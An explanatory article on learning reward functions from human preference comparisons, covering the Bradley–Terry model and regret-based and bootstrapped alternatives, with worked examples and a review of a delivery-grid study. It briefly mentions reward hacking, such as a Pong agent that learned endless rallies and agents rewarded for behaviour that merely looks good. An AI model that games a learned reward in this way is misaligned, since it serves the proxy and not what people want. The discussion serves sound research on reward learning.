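# Learning reward functions from human preferences when people cannot work out optimal behaviour

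## What is learned when a machine learns a reward from human preferences?

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people teach a machine what to do by comparing examples of its behaviour. A person might watch two short clips of a simulated robot and pick the better one. A program uses many such choices to estimate a reward function, which gives a number to each step of behaviour and should express what the person ultimately wants. A learning algorithm then trains the machine to collect as much of this reward as it can. Developers also use this idea to train large language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

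### Rewards, values and plans

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step an agent (the robot, program or person that acts) is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole task. A policy is a rule for how an agent acts in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

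Suppose a traveller wants to get from home to the railway station as fast as possible on a Sunday. The states are places, the actions are ways of leaving them, and the reward for an action is minus the number of minutes it takes. A bus stop is five minutes' walk from home, and the bus ride from there to the station takes ten minutes. A taxi rank is three minutes' walk in the other direction, but no taxis run on Sundays, so the best option from there is to walk home and take the bus.

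The optimal value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the total future reward expected from state $s$ if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. At the bus stop it is −10, at home −15, and at the taxi rank −18, because three minutes of walking back come on top of the journey from home. A companion quantity, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Setting out from home for the bus stop has a $Q^*$ of −5 − 10 = −15, and setting out for the taxi rank has a $Q^*$ of −3 − 18 = −21. The optimal advantage is the difference between the two quantities:

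$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Here it is zero for the bus stop and −6 for the taxi rank, because the wrong turning adds six minutes.

In this example, the walk to the taxi rank has the better reward (−3 against −5) but the lower value, because it leads to the worse journey. Anyone can measure the rewards with a watch, but the values are harder to work out because they depend on everything that could happen afterwards.

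### From comparisons to a reward function

The traveller's reward function was given at the outset, but in preference learning the algorithm cannot observe the person's reward function and has to approximate it from preferences (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*). Most later work follows a procedure that Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

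The process begins with an agent acting under its current policy. A program selects segments of the resulting behaviour, which are short stretches of states and actions that often end before the task does, and sends them in pairs to a person, the labeller, who says which is better. In the 2017 experiments, each segment was a film clip of one to two seconds. The labeller could prefer one clip, call them equally good, or say they could not be compared, which removed the pair from the data. Most of the labellers were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds on average to answer.

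To turn choices into numbers, researchers need a preference model: a formula for the probability that a labeller prefers one segment to another, given a reward function. The usual formula scores each segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment, ignoring everything before and after it. It then passes the difference between the two scores through the logistic function:

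$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\right]\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two segments, and the sums run over their steps. If the partial returns are equal, each segment has a 50% chance of being preferred. A segment that leads by one point has a 73% chance, which rises to 88% for two points and over 99% for five. Statisticians call this choice rule the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper, and also use it to compare sports teams and consumer products. Christiano and colleagues liken the difference in reward between two segments to the difference in Elo rating between two chess players, which predicts how often one beats the other. They also assume a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. In *Models of human preference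 for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed scoring a segment instead by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

With a preference model in hand, learning the reward is a matter of curve fitting. The candidate reward function $\hat r$ is usually a neural network, and the program adjusts it to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

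$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)\in D} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\Big]$$

$D$ is the collection of comparisons. The pair $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$ records the labeller's answer: (1, 0) if they preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. The loss is the sum, over all the comparisons, of the logarithm of the probability that the candidate reward function implied for the labeller's answer, with the sign reversed. An answer to which the candidate gave a probability of 88% adds 0.13 to the loss, while one to which it gave 12% adds 2.1. The reward function with the smallest loss is therefore the one under which the recorded choices were most probable.

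The formula uses only the differences in reward between segments. Adding ten points to the reward of every step therefore does not change the probabilities, provided the segments are of equal length. This means the comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the learned rewards before using them.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward as if it were the true one, so the policy also optimizes for any mistakes in that reward. In the 2017 system, people compared new clips from the policy as it improved, and their comparisons corrected the reward. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the learned reward captured only part of the task. An agent playing Pong, for example, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless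 rallies.

This approach has changed little since. *PrefO2O* (2026), a method for robot-style control tasks, still uses pairs of segments, the Bradley–Terry rule and the cross-entropy loss. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O* that most of the literature still assumes preferences depend on partial return.

### Why researchers ask for comparisons

By 2017 reinforcement learning had succeeded mostly on tasks where the reward function was easy to state, such as a game's score. Christiano and colleagues gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where the reward is hard to state. It would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want.

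In one older approach, people demonstrate a task and the machine copies them or infers a reward from what they did. This fails for behaviour that people cannot perform, such as steering a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. In another, people score the agent's behaviour directly as it learns, but such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could watch. Fitting a reward function to a modest number of comparisons avoids both problems, because the labeller only has to recognise good behaviour and the learned function scores the rest.

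A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in less than an hour. Nobody could have demonstrated the movement in that body, and it was unclear how to write a reward function for it by hand. On eight standard simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. Results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed.

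The case for comparisons over numerical scores is a little weaker than the case against demonstrations. The researchers found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. When they tested the two kinds of data against each other, comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari. A computer supplied the answers in that test, though, so the results mostly reflect how easily a program can fit each kind of data, rather than how well people can provide it.

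The clips are also kept short to save human effort. Two car journeys that each last for hours are hard to compare, as Assmus and colleagues point out, and the same amount of footage yields more answers when it is cut into more pieces. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier experiments in which people judged whole runs of behaviour, for less than ten times the human effort. They found that shortening clips helped only up to a point, because labellers spent much of their time on very short clips working out what was going on. A longer clip also gave the program more information than a shorter one, though less per frame.

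### Judging what has not happened yet

A short clip usually ends before the consequences of the behaviour appear. Suppose a labeller sees two clips of the traveller, one ending at the bus stop and the other at the taxi rank. The partial returns are −5 and −3, so the usual formula gives an 88% chance that the labeller prefers the clip ending at the taxi rank. A labeller who knows the town will almost always prefer the one ending at the bus stop, because they add to each partial return an estimate of what the traveller can still achieve from there. They are comparing −15 for the bus stop with −21 for the taxi rank.

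Knox and colleagues illustrate the same point with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape is penalised within the clips, so the partial return is higher for the first clip. The researchers suspect that their readers will prefer the second, and they are probably right.

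The choices in the data reflect both what the labeller wants and what the labeller expects. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant trying to please her should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second, but her choice alone doesn't show which case applies. A program that fits partial returns can represent Alice's expectations only as part of the reward. Christiano and colleagues had already reported that their procedure gave positive reward to behaviour that high reward typically follows, and thought this might explain why some agents trained slightly better on the learned reward than on the true one. The title of a later paper states its conclusion: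 *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023).

The labeller's expectations may be poor. A labeller may not know their own goal, how the world works, or what the best plan is.

A labeller is uncertain about the goal if, say, they don't know whether saving six minutes is worth more than a pleasant walk, a question no bus timetable can settle. Another labeller may know they want to arrive early but have a mistaken picture of the world, believing that taxis wait at the rank on Sundays and reach the station in six minutes. This labeller thinks the walk to the rank starts a nine-minute journey, so it is reasonable for them to prefer it. In chess, someone can know that the aim is to win, and know the short list of rules, but still not know the best plan. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) observe in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that a person comparing two stretches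 of play will judge them by how the game seems likely to go from the final position. Judging this exactly would require knowing the position's optimal value. Even backgammon has around $10^{20}$ positions, too many for any labeller to work through.

Preference learning is meant to discover the labeller's goal, and it assumes that the labeller has one and that their choices reflect it. It is more of a problem when the labeller doesn't know what each action actually leads to or which course of action is best, because $V^*$ depends on both. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones, which will be "less true in domains where the human has less expertise". Assmus and colleagues say more bluntly that a person who does not know the optimal policy cannot meaningfully estimate how far a segment departs from it.

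A capable machine would be most useful in domains where people cannot work out optimal behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy note that one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions that people cannot make well themselves. The backflip was easy to judge because a labeller can see within a second or two whether the robot is turning over. A labeller judging a quiet move in the middle of a chess game has nothing comparable to look at.

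## What must a person know to compare two pieces of behaviour?

Anyone who designs a preference model has to make an assumption about how far, and how accurately, labellers look beyond the end of a segment. The four main models all give each segment a score, $f(\sigma)$, and turn the difference between two scores into a probability with the same logistic function as before. They differ only in the score, and therefore in what a labeller would have to know to choose as the formula predicts.

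The differences are easy to calculate in a corridor of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7. The agent can move one cell left or right, each step gives a reward of −1, and the task ends when the agent reaches the goal in cell 7. The optimal value of a cell is minus its distance from the goal, so it is −5 in cell 2, −3 in cell 4 and −7 in cell 0. Two segments each start in cell 2 and last two steps. The agent moves right to cell 4 in segment A and left to cell 0 in segment B. Suppose the labeller knows the layout and wants the agent to reach the goal quickly.

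### Partial return: what the clip shows

For a segment that starts in state $s_0$ and reaches state $s_T$ after $T$ steps, the partial return is

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Both segments have two steps, so both score −2 and each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The labeller needs to know only what each visible step is worth to them, not what comes afterwards. According to Marklund and Van Roy, the model assumes that beliefs about the environment don't affect the choice. Under this model, someone who had no idea where the goal was would choose between A and B in the same way as someone who knew the corridor well.

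This requires little of the labeller, but in many tasks the score is almost uninformative. Knox and colleagues point to chess, go and football, where the reward stays constant until the end, and to tasks where the aim is to finish quickly. If the only reward in chess is for winning, a mid-game clip of a player needlessly losing their queen scores zero, and so does one of the player capturing their opponent's queen. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with segments that look promising but have not yet earned any reward.

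Like the other three, even this model assumes that the labeller sees everything that matters within the clip. Marklund and Van Roy note that labellers often see only part of this, and so can reward an agent for behaviour that merely looks good.

### Regret: the distance from the best possible behaviour

Knox and colleagues' alternative compares each action with the best action available at that moment. The regret of a segment is the sum of the shortfalls:

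$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Lower regret is better, so the score is $f(\sigma) = -\text{regret}(\sigma)$.

In segment A, the first step right gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent four steps from the goal. Its $Q^*$ is −5, equal to the optimal value of cell 2, so it adds no regret. The second step is also optimal, so the regret of A is 0. In segment B, the first step left gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent six steps from the goal. Its $Q^*$ is −7, which is 2 below the optimal value because the agent wastes one step and needs another to undo it. The second step left adds another 2, so the regret of B is 4. The formula gives A a 98% chance of being preferred. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* gives this example in a small grid, with the same numbers, and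 suggests that most readers will probably prefer A.

To choose in this way, a labeller needs to know, at every step, the most that the agent could still have achieved and the most that it can achieve after the action it took. The asterisks mean that these are the true quantities. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that people can follow the model by quick intuition, without laborious calculation, but the intuition still has to be close to the true quantities.

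The assumption enters the learning procedure when a program fitting a reward function with this model calculates $V^*$. For each candidate reward function, the program works out how much the best possible behaviour would earn in the task and puts that figure into the formula as though the labeller had the same one in mind. An exact calculation would take a lot of computation, because the best behaviour can change whenever the program adjusts the candidate, so Knox and colleagues approximate it using the best policy from a set prepared in advance. The procedure doesn't collect $V^*$ from the labeller or check whether the labeller would have arrived at a similar figure.

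### Change in expected return: where the segment began and where it stopped

The regret formula contains a value for every state along the way, but when the task is deterministic, meaning that each action has only one possible result, most of them drop out. In such a task, the best total after an action is simply the reward for that action plus the optimal value of the next state:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

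Putting this into the formula for regret gives

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[V^*(s_t) - r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})\right] = V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T)\right]$$

Every intermediate state appears twice in the sum, once with a minus sign as the place where one step ends and once with a plus sign as the place where the next begins. Mathematicians call this telescoping. For segment B, which passes through cells 2, 1 and 0, it looks like this:

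$$[V^*(2) + 1 - V^*(1)] + [V^*(1) + 1 - V^*(0)] = V^*(2) + 2 - V^*(0) = -5 + 2 + 7 = 4$$

The value of cell 1 has gone, and the labeller would get the same answer whatever they thought of it.

Reversing the sign gives the change in expected return:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

Segment A scores −2 − 3 + 5 = 0 and segment B scores −2 − 7 + 5 = −4, so A again has a 98% chance of being preferred. Knox and colleagues introduced this formula as the form of regret for deterministic tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later proposed treating it as a separate model, because it gives different answers from regret when outcomes are partly random.

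The labeller now needs to know the true optimal value of only two states, however long the segment is. People might be able to compare these values without numbers. In the example of the two cars near a brick wall, the speeding car's prospects get much worse during the segment, while the scraped car's prospects improve by far more than the penalty for the scrape.

### Bootstrapped return: the labeller's own estimate

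Marklund and Van Roy drop the requirement that the labeller be right. Their score is the bootstrapped return:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The $V$ has no asterisk because it stands for whatever reward the labeller expects after the clip stops, accurate or not. "Bootstrapping" is the usual term in reinforcement learning for using an estimate in place of rewards that have not arrived yet. Marklund and colleagues give the example of choosing between two cars, which may depend on how well the buyer thinks each will age.

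If the labeller's estimates are correct, segment A scores −2 − 3 = −5 and segment B scores −2 − 7 = −9. The difference is 4, and the probability is again 98%. If the labeller expects nothing after the clip, $V$ is zero everywhere and the formula reduces to partial return. The model therefore covers people who think ahead well, badly or not at all.

In a variant from Assmus and colleagues, the labeller estimates how well the policy in the clip will do if it continues unchanged, rather than how well the best possible behaviour would do. The estimate can be wrong by up to a fixed amount in either direction. Suppose the agent in the corridor is a beginner that steps right three times out of four and left otherwise, and stays put when it bumps into the wall at cell 0. On average it will need about 6 more steps from cell 4 and about 13 from cell 0. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the scores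 are then about −8 for A and −15 for B. A's chance of being preferred rises to 99.9% because the beginner takes nearly two steps for each cell of distance.

In this version, the labeller only has to extrapolate from what they have watched. That seems easier than working out optimal behaviour, although a clip of one or two seconds may not show much about how the agent usually behaves.

The bootstrapped model assumes that the labeller has one estimate for each state and applies it consistently from clip to clip. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that a labeller might be unsure how the environment works and learn about it from the clips. For example, a labeller who sees the agent bump into a wall they did not know about will judge the next clip differently.

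The weaker assumption also leaves the program with more to learn. Under the regret model, it calculates $V^*$ from the candidate reward function, but here it must also estimate $V$ from the choices. In the corridor, a program that stored each reward and expectation as a separate number would need 16 for the rewards (eight cells with two actions each) and eight for the labeller's expectations. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, preferences of this kind still determine the right reward function.

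### Segments with a common start or a common end

A labeller can do without some of this knowledge if the two segments share a start or an end.

If both segments begin in the same state, the start value is the same in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Segments A and B both begin in cell 2, so it doesn't matter whether the labeller thinks cell 2 is five steps from the goal or fifty. Regret, change in expected return, and bootstrapped return with correct estimates all give the same probabilities if the task is deterministic and the segments start in the same state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paired segments this way in most of their experiments.

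The models can disagree sharply when two segments start in different places. Suppose segment C goes from cell 0 to cell 2, and segment D goes from cell 6 back to cell 4. Both have a partial return of −2. Every action in C is optimal, so its regret is 0, while D wastes two steps and has a regret of 4. The regret model therefore gives C a 98% chance of being preferred. But D ends closer to the goal, so its bootstrapped return is −2 − 3 = −5, against −2 − 5 = −7 for C, and the bootstrapped model gives D an 88% chance. Even if two labellers both understand the corridor perfectly, one who asks which agent behaved better will choose C, and one who asks which agent ended in a better position will choose D. Knox and colleagues found it plausible that people tend to ignore where a segment starts, and they tested a model that leaves the start out. Marklund and Van Roy point out that their model could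 include it through an additional term.

If both segments end in the same state, the end value cancels. Suppose one segment goes straight from cell 2 to cell 4 in two steps, while another first steps back to cell 1 and takes four. Their bootstrapped returns are $-2 + V(4)$ and $-4 + V(4)$. The difference is 2 whatever the labeller believes about cell 4, so the direct route has an 88% chance of being preferred. For such pairs, the bootstrapped model gives the same probabilities as partial return. A labeller with very mistaken expectations will choose in the same way as an expert, as long as both want the same thing. Under the regret model, the segments must also share a start state, because otherwise the start values stay in the formula.

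Comparing two segments by regret is equivalent to comparing them by partial return when the task is deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The end values are zero because no reward can follow the end, and the shared start value cancels. An agent that walks straight from cell 2 to the goal has a partial return of −5 and a regret of 0. One that first takes a step back has a partial return of −7 and a regret of 2, so the difference is 2 by either measure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) mentions this equivalence when explaining why its simulated labellers compare whole runs of behaviour instead of segments.

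When the three conditions hold, the labeller doesn't have to predict anything, because each run has already ended. But they must watch every run to its end, which short clips were meant to avoid. Knox and colleagues add that people may not give the end of a run a value of zero. An agent that finishes early could go on to do other useful work, and a labeller might give it credit for that.

### Good decisions and good luck

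In the corridor, a good decision always leads to a good result. Knox and colleagues use a lottery ticket to show what happens when it does not. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has a 5% chance of paying 10. The agent can buy one or keep its money, and the draw ends the task. A ticket pays 0.5 on average, so buying one has a $Q^*$ of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Keeping the money has a $Q^*$ of 0, so it is the best action, and the optimal value at the start is 0.

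| What happens in the clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps its money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent buys a ticket and wins | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| The agent buys a ticket and loses | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

A winning ticket gains 9 but has a regret of 0.5, because buying it was a mistake when the agent made the decision. Under the change in expected return model, a labeller will almost certainly prefer the winner to the agent that kept its money. The chance is only 38% under the regret model, which also makes the labeller equally likely to prefer the winner or the loser, since both made the same decision.

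The gap between the two models is a measure of luck. For each step, it is the amount by which the actual result beat the average result of that action:

$$\text{luck} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The winner's luck is 9 + 0.5 = 9.5, and the loser's is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Their average, weighted by probability, is zero. The change in expected return is luck minus regret, which is 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 for the winner and −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 for the loser. Luck is always zero when chance plays no part, which is why the two models agree in the corridor.

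A labeller who judges by results only has to see the draw, but one who judges by regret has to know the odds, which the clip doesn't show. If the chance of winning were 15% instead of 5%, the clip of the winning agent would look the same, but a ticket would bring in 1.5 on average, so buying one would be the right decision. The agent that kept its money would then be the one with a regret of 0.5.

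The same problem arises outside lotteries. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built a game in which a delivery vehicle can enter a tunnel and come out of another at random. This is a sensible gamble when the vehicle is far from its destination. When it is close, it will probably end up further away, though it sometimes comes out closer. To judge the decision fairly, a labeller has to consider all the exits the vehicle might have come out of, as well as the one it did.

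Neither kind of judgement is obviously better for learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both. Preferences between results show that winning is better than losing, and preferences between decisions show that buying a ticket is a bad idea.

### What the regret model assumes about people

Knox and colleagues name three assumptions behind their model. One is that people's choices follow the logistic rule, so people pick the worse of two segments more often when the segments differ less in regret. Economists and psychologists have long used this rule, called the Luce–Shepard choice rule, and the other three models also include it in the versions given here.

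Another assumption is that when chance plays a part, people prefer the better decision to the luckier result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can prefer either, depending partly on their training and how the question is put to them. The researchers think the deterministic form of regret, which is the change in expected return with its sign reversed, would better fit labellers who judge by the results they see.

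The third is that people can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues compare this to the common assumption in imitation learning that human demonstrations are optimal, or nearly so. Recognising good behaviour can be much easier than producing it, as the backflip showed. But it is harder to recognise that a segment is optimal than that it is not. A labeller can find fault with segment B by noticing one better action, but to be sure that a segment has no regret, they need to know that there was no better action at any step. A chess player of modest strength can see that giving away a queen was a mistake, but may not know whether a quiet move was the best one available.

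The formula also requires people to know roughly how large the mistakes are. A labeller might see that segment B is wasteful but think it wastes one step when it actually wastes four. If their choices follow the logistic rule, they will pick B 27% of the time, while the regret model predicts 2%.

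## Why assume that people can estimate optimal values?

The regret model assumes that the labeller knows, at every step, the highest return the agent could still achieve. Knox and colleagues expected real people to fall short of this, but proposed the model for two reasons. In theory, preferences based on regret contain enough information to determine optimal behaviour, while preferences based on partial return sometimes do not. In an experiment, the regret model also predicted people's choices better than the partial return model did.

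### What unlimited preferences would determine

Suppose a program collects unlimited preferences for every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, from a labeller who answers exactly as a given preference model predicts. The program then picks a reward function with the smallest cross-entropy loss. Knox and colleagues call the preference model identifiable if this function always has the same set of optimal policies as the labeller's own reward function, whatever the task and the length of the segments. The two functions can still differ, because doubling every reward, for example, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

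The regret model is provably identifiable. With unlimited data, any reward function that minimises the loss gives the same preference probabilities as the labeller's own reward function for every pair of segments. These probabilities rank all the segments by regret, because the labeller picks the segment with lower regret more than half the time and is equally likely to pick either if their regrets are equal. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only when every action in the segment is optimal, so the top-ranked segments are exactly those made up entirely of optimal actions.

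The top-ranked segments contain all the optimal actions in the task and no others, and a policy is optimal if it uses only those actions. The learned reward function and the labeller's own rank segments in the same order, so they have the same top-ranked segments and the same optimal policies. In the corridor, the top-ranked segments are the ones that head straight for the goal, so the program learns that the agent should always move right. A labeller who made no random errors and always picked the segment with lower regret would reveal the same top-ranked segments.

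The theorem assumes that the labels come from the formula, which contains the true $V^*$. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this. They set aside whether people can give such preferences and ask which model researchers would want people to follow, if researchers could choose. The proof also requires labellers to recognise segments with zero regret, which is harder than spotting a mistake. If labellers used mistaken estimates of $V^*$, they would rank highest the segments they believed to be optimal, and the program would have no other information to correct their mistakes.

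A similar trade-off appears when researchers try to infer what someone wants by watching them learn a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that an observer can recover the learner's whole reward function, within some error, if the learner chooses actions by a rule like the logistic one. But the paper acknowledges that following this rule perfectly requires perfect estimates of every action's value. Under the weaker assumption that the learner's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, an observer can generally work out only the preferred action in each state.

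### Where partial return falls short

Partial return has no such general guarantee, and Knox and colleagues give several counterexamples. In one, an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is better because it gains 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, the gamble would lose 0.5 on average, and the safe action would be better.

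Suppose a labeller always picks the segment with the higher partial return. They prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9. The two tasks produce identical preferences, so no amount of data can show which action is best. A labeller who judges by regret would prefer both gambling segments to the safe one when the prize is 11, and would prefer the safe segment to both gambling segments when the prize is 9.

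In principle, random errors solve this problem. Under the logistic rule, about once in 60,000 comparisons a labeller will prefer playing safe to winning if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. A program with enough data could tell these rates apart. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise "an undesirable crutch", because the noise is usually meant to represent human error, and there is little reason to expect human error to follow an exact formula. They also simulated ten tasks with a gamble between winning 1,000 and losing 50. Even with noisy labels, the regret model led to near-optimal policies in all ten, and the partial return model in none.

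Partial return can also fail when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly, with a reward of −10, or by a detour of two steps, each with a reward of −4. The detour is better, but it would be worse if the reward for each step were −6. A labeller who compares single steps without error will prefer either step of the detour to the direct exit in both cases, because they never see the detour's total reward. Knox and colleagues show how to build a task like this for segments of any length.

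Partial return also leaves the zero point of the reward undetermined, which is a problem in tasks where some runs last longer than others. If the program adds 2 to every reward in the corridor, each step gives +1 instead of −1, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Segments A and B still have equal partial returns, so the partial return model predicts the same preference between them under both reward functions. The regret model predicts different preferences, because different actions are now optimal.

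When segments are one step long, preferences based on partial return also don't reveal the discount factor, which is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 2 one step from now is worth 1.8, so the agent should wait for it rather than take a reward of 1 now. With a factor of 0.4, the later reward is worth only 0.8, so the agent should take the 1. A one-step segment's partial return is the same in both cases because it includes only the immediate reward, but its regret differs because $V^*$ includes later rewards.

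Researchers can work around the last two problems by supplying the discount factor themselves, making all runs the same length, or setting the reward to zero after a task ends and including some segments that end early. Knox and colleagues point out that each of these adds something to the learned reward that did not come from the labeller. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) still counts identifiability as an advantage of regret over partial return. But identifiability isn't an argument for assuming that labellers know the true $V^*$, since Marklund and Van Roy proved a similar result for bootstrapped return, which allows the labeller's expectations to be wrong.

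### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues studied how people choose by asking subjects to compare short routes of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. They recruited the subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each move gave a reward of −1, or −2 on brick. Some cells contained a coin, which added 1, or a roadblock, which subtracted 1. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gave −50, and either one ended the run.

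The subjects first read instructions that gave these rewards in dollars, then played practice rounds that taught one or two rules at a time, and drove the van twice on the map used in the study. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Of the 143 people who took part, the researchers excluded 58 for poor scores on a test of the rules, and another 35 for preferring a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences.

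The researchers had set the rewards, so they could calculate the partial returns and optimal values and measure how well each model predicted the answers. Since the map involved no chance, regret depended only on the partial return and the values of the first and last cells. They also fitted a model that could give these three quantities any weights.

| Model | Weight on start value | Weight on partial return | Weight on end value | Prediction loss |
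|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | – | – | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Fitted weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

A lower loss means better predictions. The regret model beat partial return, but neither predicted individual answers well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means that it typically gave the subject's answer a probability of 56%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Subjects could also answer "same", and each such answer adds at least 0.69 to the loss whatever the model predicts. In the main round of data collection, the researchers chose many pairs because the two models disagreed on them, which probably made the gap between the models wider than it would be for random pairs.

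The fitted weights are closer to regret than to partial return. People gave the value of the final cell almost as much weight as the rewards within the segment, and the value of the starting cell about half as much. Within groups of pairs that had the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment with the larger increase in value from starting cell to final cell, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This suggests that the values had an influence of their own.

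Better predictions do not guarantee better behaviour, so the researchers also trained policies on the learned rewards. They split the preferences into batches of different sizes, learned a reward function from each batch, and scored the resulting policy on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is the best possible. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to scores above 0.9, the researchers' threshold for near-optimal, though the regret model's scores were usually slightly higher. With batches of about 90, 36 or 18, the regret model led to near-optimal scores more often. It also did at least as well as a model that left out the starting cell.

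The largest difference in the study had another cause, the problem of the added constant. When the researchers used only the 1,437 preferences from the main round, the regret model scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random movement. They then added a second round of comparisons to help partial return, including some with segments that ended early, and it recovered. When they removed only the comparisons with early endings, its score fell back to −12.7, because the remaining data could not determine whether each extra move was good or bad. This is a weakness of partial return, but it is not evidence of how well people estimate values.

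### Did the subjects know the optimal values?

Knox and colleagues designed the map so that bad behaviour would be easy to spot but optimal behaviour would be hard to work out from most cells. They expected people to break the regret model's assumption to some extent, but the model still did better than partial return. This is good evidence that the regret model can be useful even when labellers are not perfect planners.

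It is weaker evidence that people can estimate optimal values. The training had taught the subjects what everything was worth and what every move did, and the researchers had excluded people who did not seem to understand. The subjects only had to plan, on a map of a hundred cells that they had already driven across twice.

On this map, the best plan from every cell ends at the destination, so the optimal value of a cell is 50 minus the net cost of the best route there. Someone with only a rough estimate, based on whether the van was getting closer to the destination, would often prefer the same segment as someone who had worked out $V^*$ exactly. The subjects gave preferences, not estimates of value, and all the forward-looking models in the study used the true $V^*$. The results therefore show that people look ahead and that their expectations are related to the true values, but not how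 large their errors are or what would happen in a task that they could not plan at all.

A simulation by the same researchers suggests that errors could matter. They generated 100 random delivery maps and had simulated labellers follow each model exactly. When the program assumed the correct model, it learned near-optimal policies from three preferences on 51 maps with regret and 41 with partial return. With 3,000 preferences, it did so on 96 and 91. When the program assumed the wrong model, using regret for labels that came from partial return did more harm than the reverse, so learning with the regret model may be more sensitive to labellers who depart from it. Knox and colleagues were not worried by this, because people do not seem to follow partial return. But they did not simulate labellers who tried to judge regret and got the values wrong.

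Later researchers have relied heavily on this study. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites it as a reason not to simulate human labels with partial return on short segments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built on it with experiments in similar grids that tried to bring people's choices closer to a chosen model. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) cites it when calling partial return a flawed assumption.

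### Calculating optimal values during learning

Even if the regret model describes labellers perfectly, it takes a lot of computation to use. The program must solve a new planning problem each time it adjusts the candidate reward function, which may happen thousands of times.

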